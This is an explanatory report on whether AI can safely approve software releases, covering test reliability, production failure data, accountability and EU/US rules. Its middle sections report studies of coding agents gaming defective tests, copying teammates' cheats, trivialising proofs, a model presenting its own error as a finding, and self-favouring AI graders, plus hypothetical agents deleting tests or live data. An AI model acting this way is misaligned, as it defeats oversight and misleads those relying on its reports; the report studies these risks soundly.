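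Unlike Meta's original formula, Prime Video's model uses only the change itself, because the company reorganises its services so often that their history soon goes out of date. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* reports a recall of 78.8% and a precision of 92.6% on 2024 data kept out of training. In the shop's example, a gate with this recall and precision would stop 39 of the 50 bad changes and only about three good ones.

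This holds only if 5% of the changes in the test data were bad, as in Prime Video's history. Researchers often balance such data so that good and bad changes are equally common. If Prime Video's researchers did that, the same results would mean about 60 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary changes, and precision would fall to about 40%. The company planned to settle the question by running the model in shadow mode, where it makes predictions during live events but doesn't act on them.

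### Why passing tests is weak evidence

Many companies have no risk model and rely mainly on tests. METR, a research group that studies what AI systems can do, has measured how closely passing tests matches the judgement of people who maintain the software. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a fix, and an automated grader runs tests to check whether the fix works.

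METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models and 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change is bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%.

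Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests. On average across the five models, the share of problems solved was 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the automated grader.

Some of the refused fixes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the problem, so tests can miss the kinds of faults a release gate is supposed to catch. Only these faults are likely to harm users on the day of release, so METR's result doesn't mean that half of all changes that pass their tests would fail in production.

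METR gave the agents one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a fix after a first review. The reviewers had no automated checks. METR also told the reviewers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the test scores, but when it looked only at models that were the best available when released, the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

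In an earlier comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The human solutions to those tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the newer study, so the two results can't be treated as a trend. The size of changes at many companies is probably in between.

Software that works can also fail a test. In an analysis of flawed coding benchmarks, OpenAI explains that developers often write tests to check one particular solution, and those tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. To check for this, METR showed maintainers 31 failed fixes for 27 problems, and they would have accepted a failed fix for only one of the problems. But the problems came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests, and companies have seldom screened their own tests this way.

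### Agents that pass the tests without doing the task

A test is even weaker evidence if the agent that wrote the code was only trying to pass it, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, the shop's agent could write code that returns the correct £72 for an order of exactly £100, because the test uses that order, but returns the wrong price for every other order.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), the programming tasks contained a defective test, and the agents were told not to get around it. They could report the defect instead. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any others cheat.

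The models differed widely. In trials where agents saw a colleague's successful cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the defective test all 84 times. An average across six models may therefore be a poor guide to the model a company uses.

Instructions don't reliably prevent cheating outside these experiments either. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that were supposed to prove mathematical conjectures but instead redefined the symbols to make the statements trivially true.

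The tasks in Vaid's experiments encouraged cheating, because no honest solution could pass the defective test, so the 33% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat in everyday work. But real projects also contain defective tests, and an agent told to make every test pass will sometimes encounter one. If the release gate only runs the tests, it will block the work of an honest agent that reports the defect and pass the work of one that cheats.

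### How cheating spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can often see each other's earlier work. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted went on to cheat. Among agents that saw only honest work, 4% cheated, according to Newsroom America.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every improper solution, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) still cheated. The reviewer was evidently good at spotting this kind of fault, so a similar check could have kept most of the bad code out of production, though rejecting the code did much less to stop the agents from producing more.

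Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on new tasks. On a new problem with nothing to copy, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most of the experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, so they show how cheating spreads once it has started.

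*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) describes a smaller test that found no copying. It used a small program that adds 15% sales tax to a price, with one test that wrongly expected 116 for a price of 100. The only way to pass without changing the tests was to write in that answer as a special case. Some versions of the program already contained a similar special case, with a note saying that a colleague had approved it. In 200 runs, Anthropic's Claude Code never added another.

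Mawer's explanation is that agents learn to cheat from what a system accepts, and that an old cheat in the code is a weaker signal than a rule that rewards passing tests. The choice of models could also explain the result, since Mawer used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are closely related to the model that flagged the defect every time in Vaid's trials. Each run also had only one agent, with no teammates to imitate.

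Mawer was more worried that, in the 80 runs where the agent's code contained the old special case, none of the agents removed it. The special case returned the wrong tax for one price, and a reviewer who looked only at the new lines would have left it there too.

### When one model writes and reviews

Using a second AI to check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the shop adds a second reviewer that, like the first, catches 80% of bad changes and wrongly stops 10% of good ones. If the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, the second catches eight of the ten bad changes the first missed. That leaves two bad changes among the roughly 770 that pass both reviewers, or 0.3%, which is low enough for automatic release even when a failure costs $100,000.

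If both reviewers run on the same model, the second may miss the same faults and catch only two of the ten. Then 1.0% of the changes that pass are bad, and the shop should still have a person check them. In both cases the second reviewer stops about 85 more good changes, so the shop could add a lot of delay for little extra safety.

The problem is worse when the same model also wrote the code, because its review, like its tests, may repeat a mistake it made about the discounts.

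*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error of this kind outside code review. Epoch AI, a research group, gave leading models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, but it set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. It had the results but interpreted them using the same assumption that had caused the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, also fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

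Models may also favour their own work when judging it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this bias and sometimes increased it. A model may be less biased when the answer is either right or wrong, as with a price calculation, but whether a change is safe enough to release is often a matter of judgement.

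El Filali and Bedar (2026) write in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that any evaluation by an AI inherits that AI's biases and weaknesses. This could be one reason half the organisations in VentureBeat's June survey had a product fail a customer after it had passed their evaluations, although the survey didn't cover whether people or AI did the grading.

Using a different company's model as a second reviewer is a sensible precaution, but the two models might share some blind spots, since developers train many models on much of the same public code. Before relying on a second reviewer, the shop could collect 50 changes known to be faulty, have both AIs review them separately, and count the faults that both miss. If each misses ten and their errors are unrelated, they should have about two misses in common. If they have eight or nine in common, the second reviewer adds very little,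 since it catches only one or two of the ten faults the first missed.

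## What happens in production after AI-written code ships

Faults that both human and AI reviewers miss reach production, where companies record what goes wrong. Those records should be better evidence about AI-written code than people's opinions. But the published results conflict, partly because the companies that publish them count different things. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which draws on two years of data from 22,000 developers, concludes that incidents are rising faster than output as companies use more AI. DX's *AI's impact on quality* found almost no average difference in failed releases between developers who use AI and those who don't.

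### Five ways to count failures

The first, fourth and fifth measures in this table follow the definitions in *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the latest report from DORA, Google's yearly study. The last column gives an example of what each measure can miss.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change failure rate | Deployments that need an immediate rollback or fix, as a share of all deployments | A wrong price that nobody notices for a month |
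| Incidents per change | Production incidents divided by merged changes | Trouble that nobody records as an incident |
| Rollback rate | Releases that a person or tool reverses, as a share of all releases | Faults that the team repairs with a new change |
| Recovery time | Time from a failed deployment to a working service | How many customers the failure affected |
| Rework rate | Unplanned deployments that fix a problem users have met, as a share of all deployments | Bugs that users meet and the team leaves alone |

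A company can have many failed deployments but few serious incidents. At Meta, 5.4% of deployments failed, while only 0.17% of code changes caused a serious incident. Most failed deployments did little harm because the deployment tool stopped them early. A rise in rollbacks can be a good sign if monitoring now catches faults that customers used to find.

In DORA's survey, about 26% of respondents estimated their change failure rate at between 8% and 16%, and another 38% estimated it was higher. Meta's deployments are unusually safe by those standards, but Meta counted failures automatically, while DORA's respondents probably relied mostly on memory.

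### More changes at the same failure rate

Suppose the online shop releases 100 changes a month and five of them fail. With AI it releases 200, and ten fail. The failure rate is still 5%, so each change is no more likely to fail, but customers now experience a failure about every three days instead of every six. If the shop also cuts its average recovery time from two hours to one, customers have ten hours of trouble a month, the same as before. A company could accurately report the failure rate, the number of failures or the total hours of trouble, and choose whichever suits it.

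Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring live systems, reports in *30 to 70 PRs a Day* that its engineers used to merge about 30 changes on their busiest weekdays and now merge about 74. By June 2026, AI had written at least 82.6% of the company's new code. Incidents increased considerably, but roughly in line with the number of changes, so the number of incidents per change stayed about the same.

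Some companies have increased their output much more. In the interview by Coelho, Jennifer Riggins quotes Anthropic as saying that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day by September. If 0.17% of those changes caused serious incidents, as at Meta, there would have been about four incidents a day in May and about 51 in September. To stay at four a day, a company would have to cut that rate to a twelfth. A safety check that was good enough in May might therefore not be good enough by September. These figures illustrate the effect of volume and are not estimates for Anthropic, whose changes may be smaller or less risky than Meta's.

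InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the growth in code changes led Spotify to review its quality controls. The company changed its testing, monitoring and capacity for rollbacks, among other things.

### Larger releases

The failure rate can also rise because a team puts more changes into each release. *20 months on a platform for real-time quality analysis of video streams* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gives figures from 13 months of one project's releases. After the project began using AI agents, releases grew from about two pull requests each to about ten, and the share of releases that the team rolled back rose from about 8% to about 17%.

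Quality per pull request seems to have improved, although the post concludes that quality got worse. The project went from one rollback per 25 pull requests to about one per 59. The agents may have written more reliable code, or split the same work into smaller pull requests.

Rolling back a release with ten changes removes all ten, even if only one is faulty, and somebody then has to find the faulty one. The share of changes that were rolled back therefore doubled, even though fewer of them were probably faulty. The team could have avoided much of this by releasing more often. Users may have noticed little, because automatic health checks caught each failure and restored the previous version before the new one was fully deployed.

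### What DORA found about instability

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in more than 100 countries between 13 June and 21 July 2025. It recruited most of them through blog posts, emails and social media, and added people from survey panels. It then compared respondents who were similar in other ways but had adopted AI to different degrees. Those who had adopted it more reported faster delivery and better code, but also more instability, which DORA measures by combining the change failure rate with the rework rate.

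The link between AI adoption and instability was modest. DORA expresses its results in standard deviations, a measure of how much respondents differ from one another. A one-standard-deviation difference in AI adoption was associated with a difference of no more than about 0.2 standard deviations in any of the report's ten outcomes. Instability appears to have had the second-strongest link with AI adoption, after how effective people felt at work.

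In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% increase in instability and a 1.5% decrease in delivery speed. In 2025, it found that AI adoption was associated with faster delivery, but still with more instability. DORA suggests that teams have adapted to working faster but haven't yet adapted their systems to make that speed safe.

DORA found no evidence that unstable software delivery did less harm where people had adopted more AI. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. DORA was testing the argument, made by some people, that instability matters less if AI also helps teams repair faults quickly.

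The DORA report's summary says AI adoption "still increases delivery instability", but a later note explains that the researchers are making comparisons and don't want to give false assurances about causes. The cautious version is preferable, partly because DORA questioned each person only once, so the survey can't show whether AI or instability came first. DORA also asked respondents about their own use of AI but about the failure rate of a whole application, so a keen AI user in a team of 20 may be reporting failures that colleagues caused without AI.

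The adoption score is also an odd measure for this purpose because it combines how readily people turn to AI, how much they rely on it and how much they trust its output. Two developers who ship the same amount of AI-written code can have different scores because one trusts AI more. The result might therefore mean that teams with more AI-written code have more failures, or that people who trust AI check its output less. Most respondents had never used an AI agent, so the survey mainly covers chatbots and code completion.

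Circei (2026) writes in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* that such comparisons will have to come from vendors, analysts and consultancies now that the yearly survey has stopped. Circei runs Waydev, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, and advises readers to discount what vendors say, including Waydev.

DORA published a report in 2026 on the financial return from AI. InfoQ (2026) describes its sample calculator, in which the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. The rise is an assumption, not a finding, and users can replace it with their own figure. DORA (2026) also expects most organisations to go through a temporary period of instability. If so, a survey taken early in adoption would exaggerate the lasting harm.

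### What the Faros figures can bear

Faros sells a platform that collects data from a company's development tools, and its report uses records from customers instead of opinions. Faros gives these changes under high AI adoption:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |

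The comparison is apparently between periods of low and high AI use at the same organisations. That is better than comparing different companies, because a bank and a games studio would have different failure rates with or without AI.

The two incident figures are hard to reconcile. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request more than tripled, the number of pull requests must have fallen by about 54%. But Faros also reports that the rate of merged pull requests rose by 16.2%, which would mean incidents per pull request rose by only about 36%. The two bug figures are more consistent with that rate, since together they imply that each developer submitted about 20% more pull requests.

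One possible explanation is that Faros averaged the percentage changes of many organisations. Suppose incidents per 1,000 pull requests rise from one to eight at one company, an increase of 700%, and from 20 to 22 at another, an increase of 10%. The average increase is 355%, but if both companies merge the same number of pull requests, their combined incidents rise from 21 to 30, or 43%. Averages like this give great weight to companies that started with very few incidents. Headlines are most likely to use the 242.7% figure, although it is the least suitable one for predicting what will happen at a particular company.

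Even the lower figures point to a real deterioration. Unlike at Honeycomb, monthly incidents grew faster than merged changes. Faros also found that pull requests had grown by 51% and that the median review took five times as long. The number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

Faros' 2025 study found 98% more merged pull requests with AI, according to its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, while the 2026 edition found 16.2% more. AI tools improved between the two, so the difference probably has more to do with which teams Faros studied and how it compared them. The reported increase in bugs per developer went from 9% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, but for the same reason, this may not show that AI-written code is getting worse.

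### Other company data

DX also sells software for measuring engineering teams, and it now belongs to Atlassian, which sells an AI coding tool. DX found that AI users had a change failure rate only 0.11% lower than non-users, which is effectively no difference. But results varied widely between companies, and DX warns that many had seen significant harm.

A later DX report covers more than 400 companies in the first quarter of 2026. The report lists rising change failure rates among the risks to quality, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for developers. That weakens the earlier result as evidence that AI does no harm, although the summary doesn't give the size of the rise or the number of companies affected.

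CircleCI sells a service that builds and tests code automatically. *Don't Panic* (Meiss, 2026), a conference talk, cites the company's analysis of 28 million automated runs. Over a year, activity grew by 4% at the median team, by 59% among the top 5% of teams, and not at all in the bottom quarter. These figures measure the amount of work, not its quality. But if most teams ship only slightly more than before, a higher volume of changes can't explain much of a rise in their incidents, and a worse failure rate would be the more likely cause.

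New Relic's *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026) covers the most users, 6.6 million, but not how AI-written code performs. New Relic sells monitoring software, and the report describes how AI helps engineers deal with alerts and incidents. This help could shorten recovery times at companies whose AI-written changes fail more often. The two effects could cancel out in a measure such as total downtime, which would then show no harm from AI.

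### Whether AI caused the failures

A company that adopts AI usually makes other changes at the same time, such as cutting staff, setting tighter deadlines, or starting work on a new product. Any of these could raise the failure rate even without AI. Comparing the same company's failure rates over two years doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the other changes in that period can also affect the rates.

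If AI leads developers to submit larger changes, and larger changes fail more often, then AI has contributed to the failures even if its code is no worse than a person's. The company could fix the problem by asking for smaller changes. These failures should count in deciding whether to use AI, but a test of whether AI writes bad code should compare changes of equal size.

AI use can also cause incidents when no code change is faulty. Smith (2026), in *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure*, describes five outages in one month at GitHub, where many companies store, test and release their code. The article links the outages to two services whose growth had outpaced GitHub's infrastructure: Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and Actions, which runs automated tests and releases. A company that can't release an urgent fix during an outage has a production problem of its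 own. Its incident count would rise with the industry's use of AI, and better review of its own code wouldn't prevent that.

To link a failure to AI, a company needs to record who or what wrote, tested and approved the change. It needs the same records for changes that did not fail, so that it can compare failure rates. Suppose AI wrote 30 of a company's last 50 failed changes. If AI wrote 800 of all 1,000 changes in that period, its failure rate was 3.75%, while people's was 10%. People's rate may be higher because they kept the hardest changes for themselves.

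Few of the published figures come from records this detailed. Meta's data on RADAR are an exception because they identify changes that an AI wrote or approved, but RADAR selects changes that it predicts will be safe. In Manji's study of Bashi AI, an AI agent had worked under a person's name, which shows how easily these records can be wrong.

### Experiments and control groups

An experiment that assigns AI use at random could avoid most of these problems. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI made them about 20% slower. It started a larger one that August. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that the new data are unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably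 changed who volunteered.

These experiments measured speed, not failures in production, but a trial that measured failures would have the same problem. The developers who refuse to take part are likely to be those who get the most from AI, and perhaps those who use it most carefully, so the remaining participants would be less and less typical.

Companies can instead compare teams that adopt a tool with similar teams that haven't, as Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* did for Rovo Dev, the company's own AI coding tool. The study matched each repository that adopted the tool with similar ones that did not, and compared the change in merged pull requests over time. Adopters merged 19% more. Matching on past activity guards against comparing a growing team with a shrinking one, but it can't rule out that adopters differed in ways Atlassian didn't measure.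 The same design would work for rollbacks or incidents, and would be much more informative than simply comparing users with non-users.

A staged introduction would be better still. The shop could randomly assign half of its teams to get AI agents in January and the other half to get them in July, then compare failures between the two groups over the first six months. Fewer people would object, since everybody gets the agents eventually.

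Such a trial would need about 8,000 deployments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 6%, the increase that DORA's calculator assumes. A company that deploys 200 times a month would need almost seven years. Only large companies, or several smaller ones that pooled their records, could measure an effect of that size directly. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% would take only about 430 deployments in each group.

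### Harm that failure rates don't record

In the foreword to DORA's report, Gene Kim, who helped start the research, lists problems that AI use can lead to, including silently deleted tests, obviously broken features and deleted production data. Of these, only the broken features are clearly the kind of failure a release gate is meant to stop.

Deleting tests weakens the release gate. If the shop's agent can't get a test of the discount code to pass and deletes the test, the remaining tests pass and the change goes ahead. No AI has formally approved the release, but the agent has in effect decided it by deleting the test that would have blocked it. The shop could prevent this by requiring a person to approve any change that deletes or weakens a test, even if other changes merge automatically.

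An AI agent with direct access to a live database can delete production data without a release. In an online shop, a single command could remove every customer's orders while the program stays the same. Because nothing is deployed, the deletion bypasses code review and staged rollout and doesn't affect the change failure rate. Restoring the previous version of the program wouldn't bring the orders back. The shop would need a recent backup that the agent can't reach, and an account for the agent that has no permission to delete live data.

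## Who answers for a release that AI approved

A backup can restore the shop's orders, but somebody still has to tell customers what happened and compensate them for their losses. If a person approved the faulty release, most companies would start by asking that person to explain it. A company that lets an AI approve releases should decide beforehand whom to ask instead, and the law may already settle who pays.

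### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose one AI agent rewrites the code that calculates a shop's discounts, another approves the change, and the deployment tool releases it overnight. By morning the shop has overcharged 3,000 customers. "Who was responsible?" could mean who caused the error, who is to blame, who is liable, or who should explain what happened.

The causes of this failure include the faulty code, the approval and the lack of a test with two discount codes. An AI can cause a failure, just as a worn brake can. Blame belongs to someone who acted wrongly and could have acted differently, such as a manager who let the AI approve price changes after testers had warned that it misread them. Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty, and a company can be liable even if nobody was careless. The duty to explain requires finding out what happened, telling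 the people affected and changing whatever allowed it.

In this example, the agents caused the overcharging, the manager is to blame, the company owes the refunds, and the head of engineering has to explain what happened. An AI could draft the explanation, but it can't pay a refund and has nothing to lose. *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)* (Willison, 2026) discusses Apple's term for the person ultimately accountable for a project. Willison thinks an AI agent should never have that role, because machines can't take accountability for what they do.

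Surveys seldom separate these meanings. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security and privacy, asked more than 3,400 people in those fields who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error at their organisation. The most common answer was the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the chief information security officer (13%), while 20% didn't know. Some respondents may have been thinking of who would be sued, and others of who would face the regulator. The LeadDev question about AI-written changes, to which nearly half answered "the person who requested the change", was just as broad.

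### The argument for letting AI approve releases

In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming guide *Clean Code*, wrote that he no longer read any of the code his AI agents produced, because that was the only way to benefit from their speed. Instead, he constrained the agents with tests and other measures. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes his comparison with a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions that programmers don't review either.

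Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, considers what would follow if companies released software this way. Written out in full, the argument for delegation has four premises:

1. People who review code also miss faults.
2. An AI therefore only has to do better than people.
3. The company can reverse the errors that still get through.
4. Somebody still answers for the result.

Seemann, a programmer who had earlier been sceptical of AI-written tests, accepts the first two. He thinks the third holds only for minor errors, and he regards the fourth as a warning to programmers. He sees no inherent barrier to AI doing better than people, but he doesn't claim that it already does.

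### People also miss faults

Seemann cites research in which code review was one of the more effective ways to find bugs but still missed some. A check that misses bugs can still be worth having. The comparison between an AI agent and a compiler is also weaker than it looks. A compiler follows fixed rules and starts from an exact statement of what the program should do. An agent may start from a request such as "let customers combine discount codes" and has to guess the rest.

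Martin's constraints deal with part of this problem. One is mutation testing, in which software makes small deliberate faults in the code, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and checks whether the tests fail. This exposes tests that check nothing. It would not expose a test that requires a price of £70 when the shop wanted £72, because that test would still catch the deliberate faults. Martin also used Gherkin tests, which describe the program's behaviour in structured everyday language. Somebody who knows the pricing rules could spot the wrong price there without reading any code. Seemann points out, though, that the most common mistake in test-driven development is leaving a test unwritten.

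By September Martin's confidence rested more on the agents than on the constraints he had relied on in July. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes him as writing that the agents had improved so much that he no longer needed his "harness", meaning these constraints, and that perhaps nobody needed more than a very loose one. Martin doesn't mention a return to reading code in that passage, so he seems to have moved towards fewer checks. Neither of the quoted posts gives a count of the faults that reached users, and Fowler found Martin's posts on the subject frustratingly short of detail. The posts show what one experienced programmer is comfortable with, which is weak evidence that the practice is safe for a company.

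### Doing better than people

Seemann compares AI-driven releases with self-driving cars, which don't have to be perfect to be safer than human drivers. The comparison depends on whether a company measures safety by the number of faults or by their cost. If a shop's human reviewers let through ten faults a year at $2,000 each, the faults cost $20,000. An AI might let through only five, but if four cost $2,000 each and one, in the payment code, costs $50,000, the total is $58,000.

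An AI may also repeat the same errors more consistently than people do. A reviewer who misses a fault when tired on Friday afternoon might catch it on Monday. A model that applies the wrong rule for combining discounts may miss the same discount fault every time, at every shop that uses the model.

It also matters which reviewers the company compares the AI with. An AI can easily outperform a reviewer who has to approve 40 changes in an afternoon, so a company that has neglected its reviews could use their poor quality to justify delegating approval to AI. A fairer comparison would be with a reviewer who has enough time, or with a person and an AI working together. Very few companies have made either comparison.

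A company that knows its break-even failure rate has compared only its own costs. Automatic release saves the company the price of reviewing each change, but customers bear part of the loss when a release fails. If the company leaves their lost time and unclaimed refunds out of the calculation, automatic release will look cheaper than it is.

### Reversing an error

Seemann calls an error benign if someone can correct it once it is discovered. His examples include a misaligned button and a wrongly applied discount. The other extreme includes the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft whose loss cost $327.6 million, and the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses. Errors that make people miss a flight, lose their insurance cover or receive the wrong tax bill fall between these extremes.

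An error's class can depend on the circumstances. Seemann lists a traffic signal stuck at red among the benign errors, but it could hold up an ambulance. A refund makes up for most overcharges, but not for one that emptied a customer's account and caused them to miss a rent payment.

A company therefore needs to know whether it can notice an error soon enough, find everyone affected, and compensate them, as well as whether it can restore the previous version. The shop could correct an overcharge this way because it keeps a record of every order, but it could not undo a leak of home addresses, because strangers would still know them.

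### Somebody to answer for the result

Seemann imagines a programmer telling a judge that the language model wrote the bug. The judge replies that the programmer signed off on the release, and that a court can sentence a person but not a model. An earlier post on the same site, ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026), predicts that AI companies would avoid the blame by saying they never meant their systems to work unsupervised, and that managers would avoid it by saying they paid engineers to understand the technology. The post mentions James Liang, an engineer who went to prison for his part in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

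Liang's case is a poor parallel for an accidental bug, because he admitted to helping deceive regulators. A US court imprisoned a Volkswagen manager, Oliver Schmidt, for longer than Liang. Criminal punishment for unintended harm usually requires at least serious carelessness, and an ordinary software fault is more likely to lead to a claim against the company than to a prosecution. An engineer who takes the blame inside the company is more likely to lose their job than go to prison.

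The company can pay compensation without being able to explain the failure. GitLab, which sells a platform for developing and releasing software, commissioned a Harris Poll survey of 1,528 developers and technology buyers in 2026. It found that 87% were confident their team could determine within 24 hours whether AI-generated code had contributed to a production incident. But of the organisations that had had an incident in the past year, 34% could not determine this. The two figures cover different groups, so they don't show exactly how overconfident respondents were, but they suggest that many had not tried to trace an incident to AI-generated code.

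GitLab defines accountability as the ability to say where a piece of AI-generated code came from, what it was meant to do and who is responsible for it in production. According to the company's press release, most organisations can't answer those questions, but the published figures don't support that claim. For example, 43% of respondents, less than half, said they could not reliably tell AI-generated code from human-written code. When an AI approves a release, knowing what evidence it had may matter more than knowing who wrote the code.

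ISACA's poll had similar results. Of those polled, 43% reported high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators, while 27% had little or none. In the European part of the poll, described in ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026), only 11% were completely confident. If nobody can reconstruct why the shop's AI approved the discount change, the shop can refund the customers but can't be sure of stopping the next such change.

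The argument for delegation therefore holds for changes whose errors do little harm, are quick to notice and can be fully reversed, if the company has measured how often the AI is wrong. For other changes, a low average failure rate is not enough to justify delegation.

### Whether a sign-off only supplies someone to blame

A company could respond by asking a person to approve every release. But if an engineer has four hours to approve 40 changes that the AI has already examined, that leaves six minutes for each, and the engineer will mostly repeat the AI's verdict. If a change fails, the approval record will still show the engineer's name.

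The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest person can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Blog Too Far (2026) makes the same complaint about the phrase "human in the loop" and notes that companies rarely consider accepting the blame for an inaccurate product themselves.

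Seemann sees a similar arrangement in Denmark, where the traffic authority approved Tesla's driver-assistance system in June 2026 on condition that the driver remains responsible. He expects people to "play the odds". After months without an accident, a driver is tempted to stop watching the road, just as an engineer whose last 500 approvals caused no trouble is tempted to stop checking releases carefully.

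A common argument for accountability is that people behave differently when their name is on a decision, and some experimental evidence supports this. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that participants in a simulated flight task relied less blindly on a computer's advice if they expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance. But the participants had the information they needed to notice the computer's mistakes. Accountability can make a reviewer use the available time better, but it can't give a reviewer who has six minutes more time to check the release.

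A sign-off is a real check if the approver has time to examine the change, can see evidence that doesn't come from the AI, and can refuse without pressure from a manager to justify the delay. If an approver has never refused in 2,000 releases, the AI may be excellent or the approver may be missing faults. The company should plant a few faults to see whether the approver catches them.

The company can also name someone to answer for the decision to delegate. The shop's head of pricing could sign a rule that lets the AI release certain changes for the next six months, after seeing how often it was wrong in the previous six. If the rule turns out to be careless, the blame falls on the person who could have written a different one. This seems fairer than blaming whoever was on duty, and the head of pricing has only one decision to study.

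Many teams seem to want both AI and human checks. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind*, reports on a survey of 831 engineers for the security company Black Duck. In that survey, 86% thought an AI should vet AI-written code and 84% wanted to keep a human in the loop, so at least 70% wanted both. Actual practice is less clear. In ISACA's poll, 36% said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect, and 20% didn't know how their organisation oversees AI decisions.

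### Rules on approving and releasing software

No major law explicitly permits or forbids an AI to approve a software release, but several kinds of rules affect whether it may. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers the financial controls of companies listed in the US. PCI DSS, the payment card standard, applies by contract to businesses that handle card data. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. The EU also regulates the security of digital products, compensation for defective ones, and certain uses of AI.

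| Rule | Dates | Can an AI be the approver? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In force since 2002 | Possibly, if the company can show auditors that the control works |
| Payment card standard | Version 4.0.1 published in 2024 | It can review code, but the required approval probably has to come from a person |
| EU financial resilience act | Applies since 17 January 2025 | Possibly, if it is independent of whoever made the change |
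| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Yes for a release, but not for the product's formal declaration of conformity |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 8 December 2026 | Yes, but the manufacturer is liable either way |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses | Usually yes, because most release gates fall outside the article |

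The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to assess their company's controls over financial reporting, and the chief executive and finance chief to certify the accounts. It doesn't mention code review, but to satisfy auditors, companies usually prevent anyone from both writing and approving a change to the systems that produce those accounts. An AI approver would also have to stop authors from approving their own changes, which would be hard if an author could edit the AI's instructions. Meta avoids this problem by excluding code for these financial systems from its automatic approvals. Even where an AI approves code, the two executives can't delegate their certification to it.

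**Card payments.** The payment card standard requires a review of custom software before release. If the review is manual, someone other than the author must do it, and management must approve the result. A company can use automated review instead, so an AI could do the review. But every change to a live system also needs documented approval from "authorized parties", tests, and a procedure for returning to a secure state. "Authorized parties" most naturally means people, so a company that wants to count an AI as one should ask its assessor before relying on it.

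Article 9 of the EU financial resilience act requires banks and insurers to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to their systems. Supplementary rules from 2024 require the function that approves a change to be independent of those that request and implement it. Neither text requires a person to approve each change. But if the same model writes and approves the code, the firm will struggle to show that the approval is independent. The firm's board or equivalent body keeps ultimate responsibility for technology risk, whatever it delegates.

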